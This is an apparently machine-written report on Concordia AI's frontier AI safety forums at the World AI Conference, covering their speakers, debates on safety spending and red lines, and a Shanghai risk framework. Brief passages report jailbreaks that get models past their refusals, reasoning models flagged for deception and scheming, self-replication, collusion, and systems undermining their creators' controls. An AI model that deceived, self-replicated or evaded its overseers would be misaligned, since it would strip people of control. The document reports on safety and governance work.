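# Concordia AI's frontier AI safety forums at the World AI Conference in Shanghai

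## Concordia AI, the World AI Conference and how the forums began

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. Since July 2024 it has hosted a public forum on these subjects inside the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's largest AI gathering, which takes place in Shanghai every July. Chinese scientists, policy scholars and officials speak there alongside guests from North America, Europe, Singapore and the United Nations. Concordia AI tried out the format in 2023, first in Beijing and then in Hong Kong.

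### The organizer

Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia AI. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI, according to a short biography, Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian TSE* (2025). Tse gave more detail in a late 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. He became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford, and around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. He then returned to Beijing and helped the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a non-profit research laboratory, draft ethics principles. He founded Concordia AI at about the same time. OpenAI later provided a speaker for Concordia AI's first forum, and BAAI provided the venue.

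Concordia AI's 2024 slide report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, lists the organization's three areas of work: advice on Chinese AI safety and governance, building up technical safety research in China, and international cooperation. The forums belong to the third area. By late 2025, Tse was describing the second area as direct work with AI laboratories and companies on their safety frameworks, and he named Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research laboratory, as a partner.

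Concordia AI stated in 2024 that it was not affiliated with or funded by any government or political group. It disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and said this work was unrelated to the report in question. It did not name the companies or give the sums, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of these clients also send speakers to the forums.

Concordia AI has ties to the state, although it receives no state funding. It is deputy chief expert on the safety governance committee of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. Tse says that Concordia AI also sits on national standards committees and advises government bodies. These ties probably help it get a place at a state-run conference, but may also make it harder to criticize the host.

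In a May 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, Tse said he wanted the international work to reduce an "information asymmetry". Chinese specialists followed the EU's AI Act and OpenAI's alignment research daily, he said, while their foreign counterparts often knew very little about work in China. This gap mattered in the summer of 2023, when British officials were debating whether to invite China to the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Concordia AI publicly argued for an invitation. China attended and signed the summit's declaration.

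### Four terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Concordia AI took its definition from the Bletchley summit and, like the summit, included narrower systems in dangerous fields, such as models for bioengineering, but it excluded military AI. The threshold rises as models improve. In spring 2024, Concordia AI counted GPT-3.5 as frontier AI but considered GPT-3 already below the threshold.

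*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, warned of it in a May 2023 speech. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public reference to it by the head of a major Chinese technology company.

A *red line* is a limit on capability or behaviour that no AI system may cross. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 agreed on five: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks, and deception. Concordia AI's review of the year, *AI Safety in China*, notes that Premier Li Qiang had already called human control over AI a red line at Davos that January.

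A *track-two dialogue* is a set of talks between experts from different countries outside official government channels; in "track 1.5" talks, officials join them. In 2024, Concordia AI surveyed such talks between China and Western countries and found eight on AI since 2022, only two of which dealt mainly with frontier safety. Most participants were foreign policy and military specialists, with fewer scientists or people from industry. The forums bring in more scientists and people from industry, but they are looser than track-two dialogues because speakers address an audience and have to consider what they can say in front of it.

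The Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both AI *safety*, which concerns the harm a system might do, and AI *security*, which concerns attacks on the system itself. A Chinese speaker who calls for more spending on it may mean either or both. Concordia AI writes "safety/security" when it cannot tell which the speaker means.

### The World AI Conference

Shanghai has held WAIC since 2018. The executive organizer is Donghao Lansheng Group, which the city's state-assets commission wholly owns, according to Lingua Sinica's *AI Global Forum*. At a press briefing before the 2023 conference, the Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) named its co-sponsors: the national planning commission, the industry and science ministries, the internet regulator, two national academies and the national science association.

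According to the same briefing, the programme consisted of one opening ceremony, one closing ceremony, two plenary sessions, ten themed forums and an open-ended number of "ecosystem" forums. After the event, *China's AI industry achieves fruitful outcomes* (Xie, Shen and Huang, 2023) reported a total of 133 forums, with more than 1,400 guests and over 177,000 in-person visits. Many of these forums have their own organizers. *2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference Successfully held* (Tongji University, 2023) records that several research centres, most of them at Tongji, ran one in 2023 on the ethical, legal and governance risks of intelligent technology. A place on the programme shows that the organizers accepted a forum, but it does not make the speeches government positions.

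The political rank of the conference has risen steeply since then. The ministry of industry sent a vice-minister, Xu Xiaolan, to the 2023 opening. Wang (2023) reported in *龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放* that Xu spoke about an industry worth 500 billion yuan and the plan to build a complete domestic supply chain, from chips to large models. In July 2024 Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks, and ministers and officials from more than 30 countries held a roundtable that discussed AI safety. Shi (2024) wrote in *双轮并行，“发展治理”成核心共识* that WAIC had always had a strand on governance, but never before at so high a level or with so many participants. Li returned in 2025, according to Concordia AI's conference recap, *Special Edition*.

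President Xi Jinping opened the conference on July 17, 2026. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended, as did UN Secretary-General António Guterres (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). In Fudan Development Institute's *Beyond the AI Race* (2026), Yao Xu, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, says the conference has gradually changed from a technical and industrial event to a high-level international platform. Concordia AI first held its forum at WAIC in the year the premier first attended, and by then the Chinese leadership wanted foreigners to come and discuss governance.

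### Beijing, June 2023

A year earlier, the main venue for discussing extreme risks from AI was BAAI's annual conference. Concordia AI co-hosted and moderated a full-day forum there on "AI Safety and Alignment" on June 10, 2023. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend.) The speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, the University of California, Berkeley, and the leading Beijing universities. The news site Sixth Tone later described the conference as the first to devote a full day of speeches to the subject.

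The best-known speaker was Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who called for cooperation with China on reducing AI risks and asked Chinese researchers to contribute to alignment work. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explained why superintelligence might come sooner than he had once thought and why it would be hard to control. According to the organizers' summary in Concordia AI's first newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, Huang Tiejun, the head of BAAI, argued that people know too little about building safe AI to close the discussion.

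Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi), a Turing Award winner, discussed how AI decisions could reflect everyone's interests and how countries might cooperate before an arms race began. According to Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell was more worried about companies than about states, and saw the seemingly unconstrained competition among technology firms as the most pressing concern.

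The event had some official support. Vice-minister of science Wu Zhaohui and a deputy mayor of Beijing spoke at the opening of the wider conference, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. Five months later, Wu represented China at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

### No documented session at WAIC in July 2023

WAIC took place four weeks after the Beijing forum. No published summary of a Concordia AI session at WAIC is known, most likely because there was no session. In its first newsletter, which covered that whole summer, Concordia AI described the June forum but no event in Shanghai. The spring 2024 report also lists the June forum among the organization's achievements, but not WAIC. When Concordia AI summarized the July 2024 forum, it mentioned no earlier edition.

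Its first long report, from October 2023, also suggests that the WAIC forums had not yet begun. The executive summary, which the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China* reproduces, names the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing and the BAAI conference as two Chinese conferences that had discussed frontier risks in depth that year. The same passage mentions WAIC only as one of two leading conferences where, after the release of GPT-3 in 2020, the topic was still too rare for a dedicated discussion. Concordia AI could have had a minor part in someone else's session before 2024, but the documented series at WAIC starts that year.

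According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5*, the Shanghai government announced forums on AI governance, science ethics and trustworthy AI for the 2023 World AI Conference, and the city's AI industry association held its own forum on safety and alignment later that year.

### Hong Kong, December 2023

The closest forerunner of the Shanghai forums was held on December 9, 2023, at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. Tsinghua University had run this conference since 2020 with the support of several UN agencies. In 2023 it moved to Hong Kong for the first time, and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) co-organized it. Concordia AI chaired its "Frontier AI Safety and Governance Sub-Forum", and used almost the same name in Shanghai seven months later.

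Thirteen guests discussed two questions, one for scientists and developers and one for governments. Each half of the forum had four talks followed by a panel moderated by Tse. Concordia AI's own summary is the main source for what they argued, though a recording exists and HKUST's speaker list confirms some of the names.

Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, opened with the weaknesses of large models, saying that they show unexpected capabilities but hallucinate and lack robustness. He wanted a new generation of AI with interpretable theories and methods. Zhou Bowen, then a professor at Tsinghua and later the director of Shanghai AI Lab, put more emphasis on governing models throughout their life cycle, including existential risks. He predicted that aligning a model would one day take more computing power than training it, and concluded that alignment deserved more money.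 Concordia AI reported no figures to support his prediction.

Among the foreign speakers in the first half, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic presented its AI Safety Levels, under which security requirements rise as models become more dangerous. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge doubted that developers should release frontier models for anyone to download and modify, but he did not think that keeping them closed would guarantee safety either. The panellists all agreed that testing models for dangerous abilities was important and that current tests were limited. Some thought that frontier AI favours attackers over defenders and that no single safeguard would therefore be enough.

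Gao Qiqi, a political scientist at East China University of Political Science and Law, opposed leaving the problem to engineers. He thought technical alignment could not replace governance that involves many parties and outside audits. Wan Sie Lee, of Singapore's media and communications regulator, described her country's work on testing generative AI and how hard it is to match oversight to risk. Nicolas Miailhe and Michael Frank, two Western policy specialists, thought cooperation was possible. Miailhe would start with shared goals such as peace and prosperity and leave standards for later.

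Angela Zhang, a law scholar at the University of Hong Kong, said that tension between states was leading countries to regulate AI too little. She and Chen Qi, a security scholar at Tsinghua, agreed that international governance would work only if governments talked less about competition and export controls and more about common interests. Chen expected progress to come from expert communities that keep working together. Participants also agreed that frontier risks deserved attention even if they were speculative. Their agreement is weaker evidence of Chinese opinion than it might seem, because they had accepted an invitation to a forum on those risks.

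At the end of the sub-forum, Concordia AI released a draft report in Chinese on best practices for frontier AI developers, which it had written with two Tsinghua centres and the governance centre of Shanghai AI Lab. The only government speaker among the thirteen guests came from Singapore. At WAIC in July 2024, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government gave the opening remarks, according to Concordia AI.

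## The July 2024 forum

Concordia AI held its Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum on July 5, 2024, the second day of that year's WAIC. The main account of the day is Concordia AI's own summary, though recordings of the talks are also online. The summary lists 26 guests, twice as many as in Hong Kong, including 11 who worked outside mainland China. Three of the guests belonged to the UN's advisory body on AI: the law scholar Zhang Linghan, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Ruimin He, Singapore's chief AI officer.

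Speakers asked developers to spend more on safety, but few of the guests came from companies that build frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic had sent speakers to the 2023 events, but neither is on the Shanghai guest list, and no Chinese technology company is either. American developers were represented indirectly by Chris Meserole, who runs their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Shanghai AI Lab, which trains its own models, sent four people.

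Zhuang Mudi, the Shanghai official who opened the forum, referred to the Bletchley Declaration and China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. He promised that Shanghai would support researchers in AI safety and governance and explore both tests for large models and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Concordia AI reported no budget or deadline for these promises. Its *AI Safety in China #17* reports that bureaus of the Shanghai and Beijing governments set up AI safety and governance bodies that summer, the first on July 8. That was probably too soon for the forum to have prompted it.

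Zhuang's speech fitted the official message of the week. On July 4 the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, had announced the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), which calls for promoting AI while keeping it safe, reliable, controllable and fair. According to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review*, the declaration also calls for preventing hackers and terrorists from misusing AI.

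### Safety research

The speakers were describing the AI systems of mid-2024, so their remarks about AI's abilities are now out of date, though their views on how to make AI safe have dated less.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner from Montreal, presented the interim version of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an expert review that grew out of the Bletchley summit. He stressed its finding that current technical methods do too little to reduce the risks. He called for international cooperation, risk thresholds, early warning mechanisms and investment in AI that is safe by design. The review's contributors avoid such policy proposals. China Daily reported that its 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations.

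Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, grouped the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by source. Some lie in the technology itself, some arise as it advances, and others are ethical problems that can result from proper use as well as misuse. He wanted interpretable models, control over the values that models express, technical standards, and international collaboration.

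Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, spoke about loss of control, misuse, robots and other embodied AI, and existential risk from AGI. He proposed five measures: graded rules for different models, ways to identify AI-generated content, a fixed share of research for safety, red lines, and better international communication. He had explained the same five measures in an essay dated June 6, 2024. Under the second measure in the essay, every robot would also have a registered link to a person or company, so that someone would be answerable if it did harm. His first two red lines match two of the five from the scientists' meeting in Beijing that March.

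In the essay, Zhang also expected AI to match people at handling language, images and sound within five years, at acting in the physical world within ten, and in biology within twenty, with AGI arriving in 15 to 20 years. This helps explain why he thought the risk was still manageable in 2024. In March of that year, Yicai had reported that he expected the risk to grow rapidly once AI moved from software into machines and living bodies.

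Dawn Song of Berkeley focused on how easily people can break existing safeguards. By wording a request carefully, an attacker can get an aligned model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. She described work on representation control and activation steering, in which researchers look for patterns in a model's internal activity associated with a behaviour, such as dishonesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns while the model runs. Like Bengio, she favoured systems that are safe by design, with provable guarantees. Such guarantees would cover every input that meets the proof's assumptions, including inputs nobody thought to test.

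Song then joined Shao Jing of Shanghai AI Lab, Yang Yaodong of Peking University and Zhang Zhuosheng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University on a panel. They agreed that existing alignment techniques could not ensure the safety of AI models, but they had different worries about future systems. Yang feared that AI would copy and improve itself without human involvement. Song wanted to detect early when an agent (an AI system that acts on its own towards a goal) adopts a dangerous subgoal, such as gaining power. Zhang Zhuosheng thought that harmful behaviour by agents in open environments would need to be detected from inside the model. Shao expected the risks to become most severe in particular fields, such as scientific research.

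The panel's main conclusion still held two years later. According to Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, leading AI scientists in both countries do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful.

### Safety testing

If nobody can guarantee that a model is safe, developers and regulators have to rely on tests. Meserole offered five practices for testing frontier models:

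- Allow for prompt sensitivity, because a small change in wording can change a model's answer.
- Think carefully about how much to publish about a test.
- Assess whole systems, including the tools and filters around a model, as well as the model alone.
- Test both normal use and deliberate attempts at misuse.
- Measure marginal risk, meaning the danger a system adds to what people could already do, for example with a web search.

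The last practice can change the conclusion, because a model that gives correct instructions for something dangerous looks much less alarming if a search engine can find the same instructions in a minute.

Wei Kai spoke for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. He said that understanding of how models perform had not kept up with what the models could do, and he presented CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark. Its tests in the second quarter of 2024 focused on red lines, or "bottom lines", in the development and use of AI, and on social ethics. Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Lab described test data for models that handle both images and text. His laboratory was also helping the Cyber Security Association of China write a standard for evaluating the safety of generative AI.

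In the discussion that followed, the experts agreed that current evaluations were insufficient and ad hoc. Xiong Deyi of Tianjin University wanted tests to cover misalignment and catastrophic misuse. Wei argued for independent testers and called their work a public good because it can lower the cost of safety for the whole industry. Ruimin He gave the example of Singapore, where the government had released its testing toolkit, AI Verify, as open-source software for companies to use.

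Meserole and Qiao both called for international cooperation on testing, and Meserole wanted to begin with a "shared vocabulary". His example was "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The term "red line" also varied in use. The scientists in Beijing had drawn their red lines around extreme risks, but CAICT presented its red-line tests alongside tests of social ethics. Without shared definitions, a Chinese and an American laboratory could both report that a model had passed its safety tests but mean different things.

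### Value-based and risk-based regulation

The third theme, "AI safety guidance", covered domestic rules. Risk-based regulation, best known from the EU's AI Act, sorts AI systems by the harm they might do and puts heavier duties on the more dangerous ones. Zhang Linghan, of China University of Political Science and Law, thought this approach had limitations and said China was pursuing a value-based strategy instead. Under this strategy, regulators first separate immediate risks from uncertain future effects, then consider short-term and long-term needs in the three areas of safe development, services and infrastructure. She linked the strategy to the "community of shared future for humankind", a standard phrase of Chinese diplomacy.

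The two approaches are closer than their labels suggest. Her strategy also starts by sorting risks, though by how near and how certain they are. Not all the Chinese speakers rejected the risk-based approach, and Zhang Ya-Qin's graded rules, with strict standards for uses such as medicine and driving, come close to it. The practical difference may be the order in which regulators address risks. Those who begin with immediate harms could leave the more speculative dangers of frontier AI until later. This fits Sheehan's account of Chinese rules, which began with controls on online information and moved on to labels for AI-generated content, then to companion chatbots and, most recently, to AI agents.

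On the panel, Zhang Linghan called China a "leading follower" in AI and said its rules therefore had to help the technology develop while settling who bears legal responsibility. She hoped a national AI law would serve as a "calling card" for the Chinese model abroad. Even then, the law was far from certain. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI described two expert drafts in a talk that October, *AI Policy in China*. Both had provisions relevant to frontier safety and special requirements for systems above a certain size. A senior official of the national legislature had suggested relying on existing regulations and local trials first.

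The foreign speakers had other priorities. Gaël Varoquaux, of the French research institute Inria, described France's commitment to open-source AI and its concerns about misinformation, privacy leaks, bias and the concentration of power in the industry. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley described an American policy that tried to both promote the industry and protect the public. Nitzberg and Ruimin He rejected the idea that a government must choose between regulation and innovation.

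### How much effort should go to safety?

Zhang Ya-Qin wanted 10% of AI research and development to go to safety and security. Ji Weidong, a law scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported one third. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab presented his laboratory's "45-degree law", under which safety and capability should advance at a ratio of roughly 1:1. This ratio describes progress rather than a share of research and development, so it cannot be compared directly with the other two figures.

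Zhang applied his 10%, a share of spending or effort, to different totals at different times. In March 2024, according to Yicai, he applied it to developers' funds. In his June essay he applied it to investment in large models, asked national foundations and research institutes to contribute as well as companies, and counted policy research along with technical work. At the forum he applied it to AI research and development. For a company that spends most of its money on data centres to serve customers, 10% of all funds could be several times 10% of research and development spending.

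The one-third figure had appeared in *Science* six weeks earlier, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023). They asked major technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, a category that includes work on bias as well as on loss of control. To show the shortfall, they cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, though these estimates do not measure safety's share of funding.

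Bengio, Song, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin all spoke at the forum, and all four had signed the *Science* paper. Zhang had therefore endorsed a third jointly with others, although he proposed 10% on his own. He had also helped convene the October 2023 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) near Oxford. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records that leading Chinese and Western scientists at that meeting also asked developers for a third. Zhang may have seen 10% as a realistic first step, but Concordia AI did not report his reasons.

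The 45-degree law concerns the results of AI development in capability and safety. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, returned to it in his closing remarks at the forum. He had explained it more fully the day before in a speech to the whole conference, which the Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News* covered. He showed a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, where equal improvement in both follows a 45-degree line. Zhou allowed for short-term swings, but said that a long period below the line would mean dangerous systems and a long period above it would hold back development and industrial use.

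Zhou thought AI in 2024 was well below the line. Capability was growing exponentially, while safety work was fragmented and tended to be reactive. He blamed a large gap in investment, in which he included organized research, talent, computing power and commercial incentive. To advance safety work, he proposed a "causal ladder" of three stages. Developers first align models with human preferences, then intervene inside models to learn what causes their behaviour, and finally build systems that can examine the effects of their own actions. Zhou thought the field was mostly at the first stage, with some attempts at the second.

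The law gives a direction but no way to measure progress, because safety and capability have no common unit. Suppose that a new model's score on a capability test rises from 50% to 70%, while the share of attacks it resists rises from 90% to 99%. In percentage points, capability has gained 20 and safety only 9, so development is below the 45° line. But capability errors have fallen by 40% and successful attacks by 90%, so measured by the reduction in failures, development is far above the line. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), written by Shanghai AI Lab researchers that December, treated the law as a guiding principle and added red lines and yellow, or warning, lines. The laboratory later used these lines in a risk framework.

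A laboratory's spending on safety may also not match its results. It could devote a third of its budget to safety and still fall behind if the research fails, or keep to the 45-degree line while spending little if one good method works. Budget shares are easier to state than the 45-degree law, but hard to check. Safety research is difficult to tell from capability research, and legitimate safety work can make a model more capable, as the economist Gan points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). A company could therefore meet a target partly by relabelling what it already does. The two kinds of research overlap in Shanghai AI Lab's own work. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model that the laboratory trained for safety and capability together, following the 45-degree law.

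Gan also shows that setting a percentage of computing power for safety leaves much undecided. OpenAI, for example, pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. That was a share of a fixed amount, whereas in Gan's model computing power doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share provides twice as much after half a year. Safety work is also more useful in the model when done early, because the knowledge gained reduces more of the danger still to come. The result also depends on whether the extra computing power is taken from capability research, which slows progress, or from services to customers, which does not. The Shanghai proposals, as Concordia AI reported them, did not specify timing or which other uses of computing power should be cut.

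### Safety in parallel or safety by agreement

An American and a Chinese speaker opened the last theme, international governance. Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that recent advances in AI would last, given the massive growth in computing power. He expected changing technology and geopolitics to affect cooperation, which he thought should involve more than governments. Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, said geopolitical competition and the speed of progress were widening the gap between AI's development and its governance. He wanted more safety research, flexible regulation, self-regulation by industry and closer ties between technical experts.

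The United States and China had held their first official talks on AI in Geneva that May. On stage, Cuéllar and Xue acknowledged that the two countries may have expected different things from that dialogue. Concordia AI did not report what the differences were, but one probably concerned American export controls on AI chips. Sheehan warned in 2026 that a dialogue must not become a place where China offers more safety in return for looser controls. Cuéllar saw a shared interest in exchanging best practices on safety and evaluation. Xue said China was open to working with every country, wanted a place in global discussions, and would include others in the initiatives it led.

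Official talks had to start again in 2026. That May, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Singer (2026), a Carnegie researcher, considered 2026 a much better time for such diplomacy than 2024.

Cuéllar and Xue also both valued track-two dialogues. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie specialist on Chinese AI, based his argument at the forum on such talks. He preferred "safety in parallel" to "safety by agreement". He argued that national leaders might find it hard to agree on AI safety right away, so policy and technical experts should first compare best practices, which could make a political agreement easier later. The Chinese debate had moved fast. The following month, in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024)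 judged that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

In the fuller version of the idea in his 2026 essay, each country reduces the risks of its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Contact between them is meant to make the systems in both countries safer and to let each side see what the other is doing, since leaders who know nothing will assume that their rival is being reckless. Neither purpose depends on trust. American officials cannot take a Chinese assurance at face value, but Sheehan thinks that in a long conversation they can usually tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. He would also share some safety techniques that make a rival's models slightly more capable. If a method made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would probably want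 even an adversary to use it.

This approach works best for precautions that a country would want to take anyway. It helps less when caution requires a major sacrifice, for example if one side would have to delay a powerful model while the other went ahead. Each side might then prefer that both wait, but refuse to wait alone. A binding agreement could solve this problem. Sheehan treats such agreements as a bonus and admits that safety in parallel may not be enough.

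Other speakers were more ambitious about international institutions. Robert Trager of Oxford wanted countries to agree on safety standards, with an international reporting system to give them a reason to adopt them. He did not think every part of AI governance needed international rules, and he expected several institutions to share the work. Zeng Yi spoke about red lines and the difficulty of governing AI that changes itself. He proposed a central AI office at the UN, similar to the EU's, and a long-term goal of "harmonious symbiosis", in which people and AI adapt to each other. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, thought the UN could build trust by bringing together experts from different countries.

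Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, presented the most detailed plan, a framework convention on AI. Governments would first agree on broad principles and a procedure, and then negotiate a separate protocol for each problem. The convention would aim to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks, and include all countries in the decisions. This design lets countries sign before they have settled the hardest questions, but it can be slow. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and took another five years to adopt the first protocol with binding targets, in Kyoto. Cass-Beggs himself warned the forum that people were probably underestimating how fast AI would develop, and that governments had to prepare for future systems as well as existing ones.

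## The 2025 and 2026 forums

In July 2024, speakers at Concordia AI's forum asked for better safety tests, agreed red lines and early warnings. Over the next two years, Concordia AI and its partners began to produce these and released them at WAIC. In 2025 they published a framework for managing severe risks, and in 2026 they released a new version of a platform that tracks the risks of leading models.

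### The 2025 forum

WAIC ran from July 26 to 28 in 2025, and Concordia AI called its event the AI Safety and Governance Forum, dropping the word "frontier" from the 2024 title. Concordia AI published a short summary of the forum in Chinese on its WeChat account, but mentioned it only briefly in its recap of the conference, without listing speakers or themes. The speeches it described in the recap, including those by Hinton and Bengio, took place at WAIC's main forum and plenary sessions, not at Concordia AI's forum.

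The forum was one of 16 on AI safety and governance that Concordia AI counted at the conference, up from 15 the year before. The conference had more than 100 smaller forums in all, so safety's share of the programme was about the same as in 2024, although safety now had its own plenary session.

Concordia AI also released two surveys at the conference. One covered AI safety in China from May 2024 to June 2025, and the other was, by its own account, the first comprehensive analysis of AI safety in Singapore.

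### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI released version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework during the same conference. It is a guideline for developers of general-purpose models, and Concordia AI described it as China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from such models. Developers who follow it identify risks, set thresholds, analyse and evaluate models against them, take measures to reduce the risks, and set up oversight of the whole process.

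The framework has thresholds for seven kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research and development, in which AI systems improve AI without human supervision
- strategic deception and scheming, in which a model hides what it is trying to do
- self-replication, in which a model makes working copies of itself
- collusion between AI systems

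Four of the five red lines from the scientists' March 2024 meeting in Beijing reappear here in some form. The fifth, power seeking, has no separate heading. Manipulation and collusion are new.

Each risk has two thresholds. The lower one, the yellow line, is an early warning. A model that crosses it may still be usable, but the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model and how. The upper one, the red line, marks an unacceptable risk, and a developer whose model crosses it should suspend development, deployment or both. Models below the yellow line are in a green zone, where routine deployment is acceptable as long as monitoring continues. Without the yellow line, developers might not discover a danger until the only safe response was to stop.

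To assess a model's risk, evaluators consider its deployment environment, the source of the threat, and the abilities that would make the harm possible. The source may be a criminal who misuses the model or the model itself. The risk can depend on the setting, so a model that can write attack code is less dangerous in a sealed test environment than with open access to the internet.

Concordia AI's staff contributed to a companion technical report that applied the thresholds to 18 leading models. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and for deception and scheming, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were in the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they were effective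 at influencing people. The evaluators could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said a firmer conclusion would require more detailed study of how an attack might happen.

These results cover models from mid-2025. Even for those models, a green result means only that the tests did not find a danger, and experts at the 2024 forum had agreed that existing tests were insufficient. Shanghai AI Lab also trains models itself and helped set the thresholds, so the results would be more credible if an outside group repeated the tests.

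In the same week, scientists at an IDAIS meeting in Shanghai reached a similar view on deception. Earlier IDAIS statements had mostly described such risks as future ones, but this time the scientists wrote that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls. Tse signed the statement.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described the framework as a detailed process for monitoring and managing frontier risks, and the accompanying tests as building on the best practices used elsewhere. It also reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the international safety commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul had fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy in other countries too. The state-backed laboratory that published the framework had no power to make Chinese companies use it.

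For Shanghai AI Lab, the framework was part of a larger programme called SafeWork, which Zhou Bowen announced at a WAIC plenary session on science. Concordia AI interpreted the programme as an attempt to put his 45-degree law into practice. Another SafeWork project applies formal verification to code written by AI agents, using mathematical proof to check that the code meets its specification. This is a limited step towards the provable guarantees that Dawn Song had called for in 2024, since proving that code is correct is much easier than proving that the model that wrote it is safe.

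Another speech on WAIC's main stage covered a subject of the next forum. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, warned that AI in charge of its own training would develop faster and might exceed human forecasts and control. Zheng had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI that April but had not previously spoken in public about frontier safety. The danger he described is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Yang Yaodong had raised it at Concordia AI's forum a year earlier.

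### The 2026 forum

Concordia AI held its Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum on July 19, 2026, two days after President Xi opened the conference. Wang and Gao (2026) reported for the state broadcaster CCTV, in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布*, that more than 20 experts and policymakers took part. The programme had three themes: monitoring frontier risks, loss of control over agents and emergency management, and risk management from a global perspective.

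The 2024 themes had been safety research, testing, guidance and international cooperation. The testing theme had become continuous monitoring, and a new theme covered agents and emergencies. Wang and Gao reported that leading AI companies from China and abroad took part, along with UN bodies, think tanks and Chinese research institutes. Leading AI companies had been largely absent in 2024.

Concordia AI published its main takeaways on August 11. It named five speakers in the subtitle: Bengio, Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan, Alondra Nelson and Amandeep Singh Gill. Bengio, Zhou and Xue had spoken in 2024. Nelson is an American sociologist and former White House science adviser, and Gill is the UN's envoy for digital technology. Concordia AI listed the subjects as open-weight models, recursive self-improvement and global AI governance.

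Guan (2026) also reported Bengio's argument in the press article *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速*. Bengio said that AI was improving rapidly, increasingly in reasoning, programming, scientific research and autonomous action, while safeguards might still improve more slowly. He had made a similar point in 2024, but the areas he now listed bear directly on recursive self-improvement, because an AI system that can reason, program and do research on its own has many of the skills needed to build another one.

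Tse proposed that global governance should start with seeing the risks clearly, then move to preventing them systematically, and then to coordinating the rules. His three steps roughly match the forum's three themes. Shared rules come last, much as they did in Sheehan's "safety in parallel" in 2024.

The new emphasis on agents changes what safety work has to cover. Guan explained that developers used to worry mainly about what a model might say, but now also have to worry about what an agent might do. Du Yuejin, a professor at Zhejiang University, told Guan in an interview that regulating the AI itself addressed only part of the problem. An agent also depends on data, software tools, access permissions and a company's procedures, and a fault in any of them can set off a chain of failures. At the 2024 forum, Meserole had similarly advised testers to assess whole systems as well as models.

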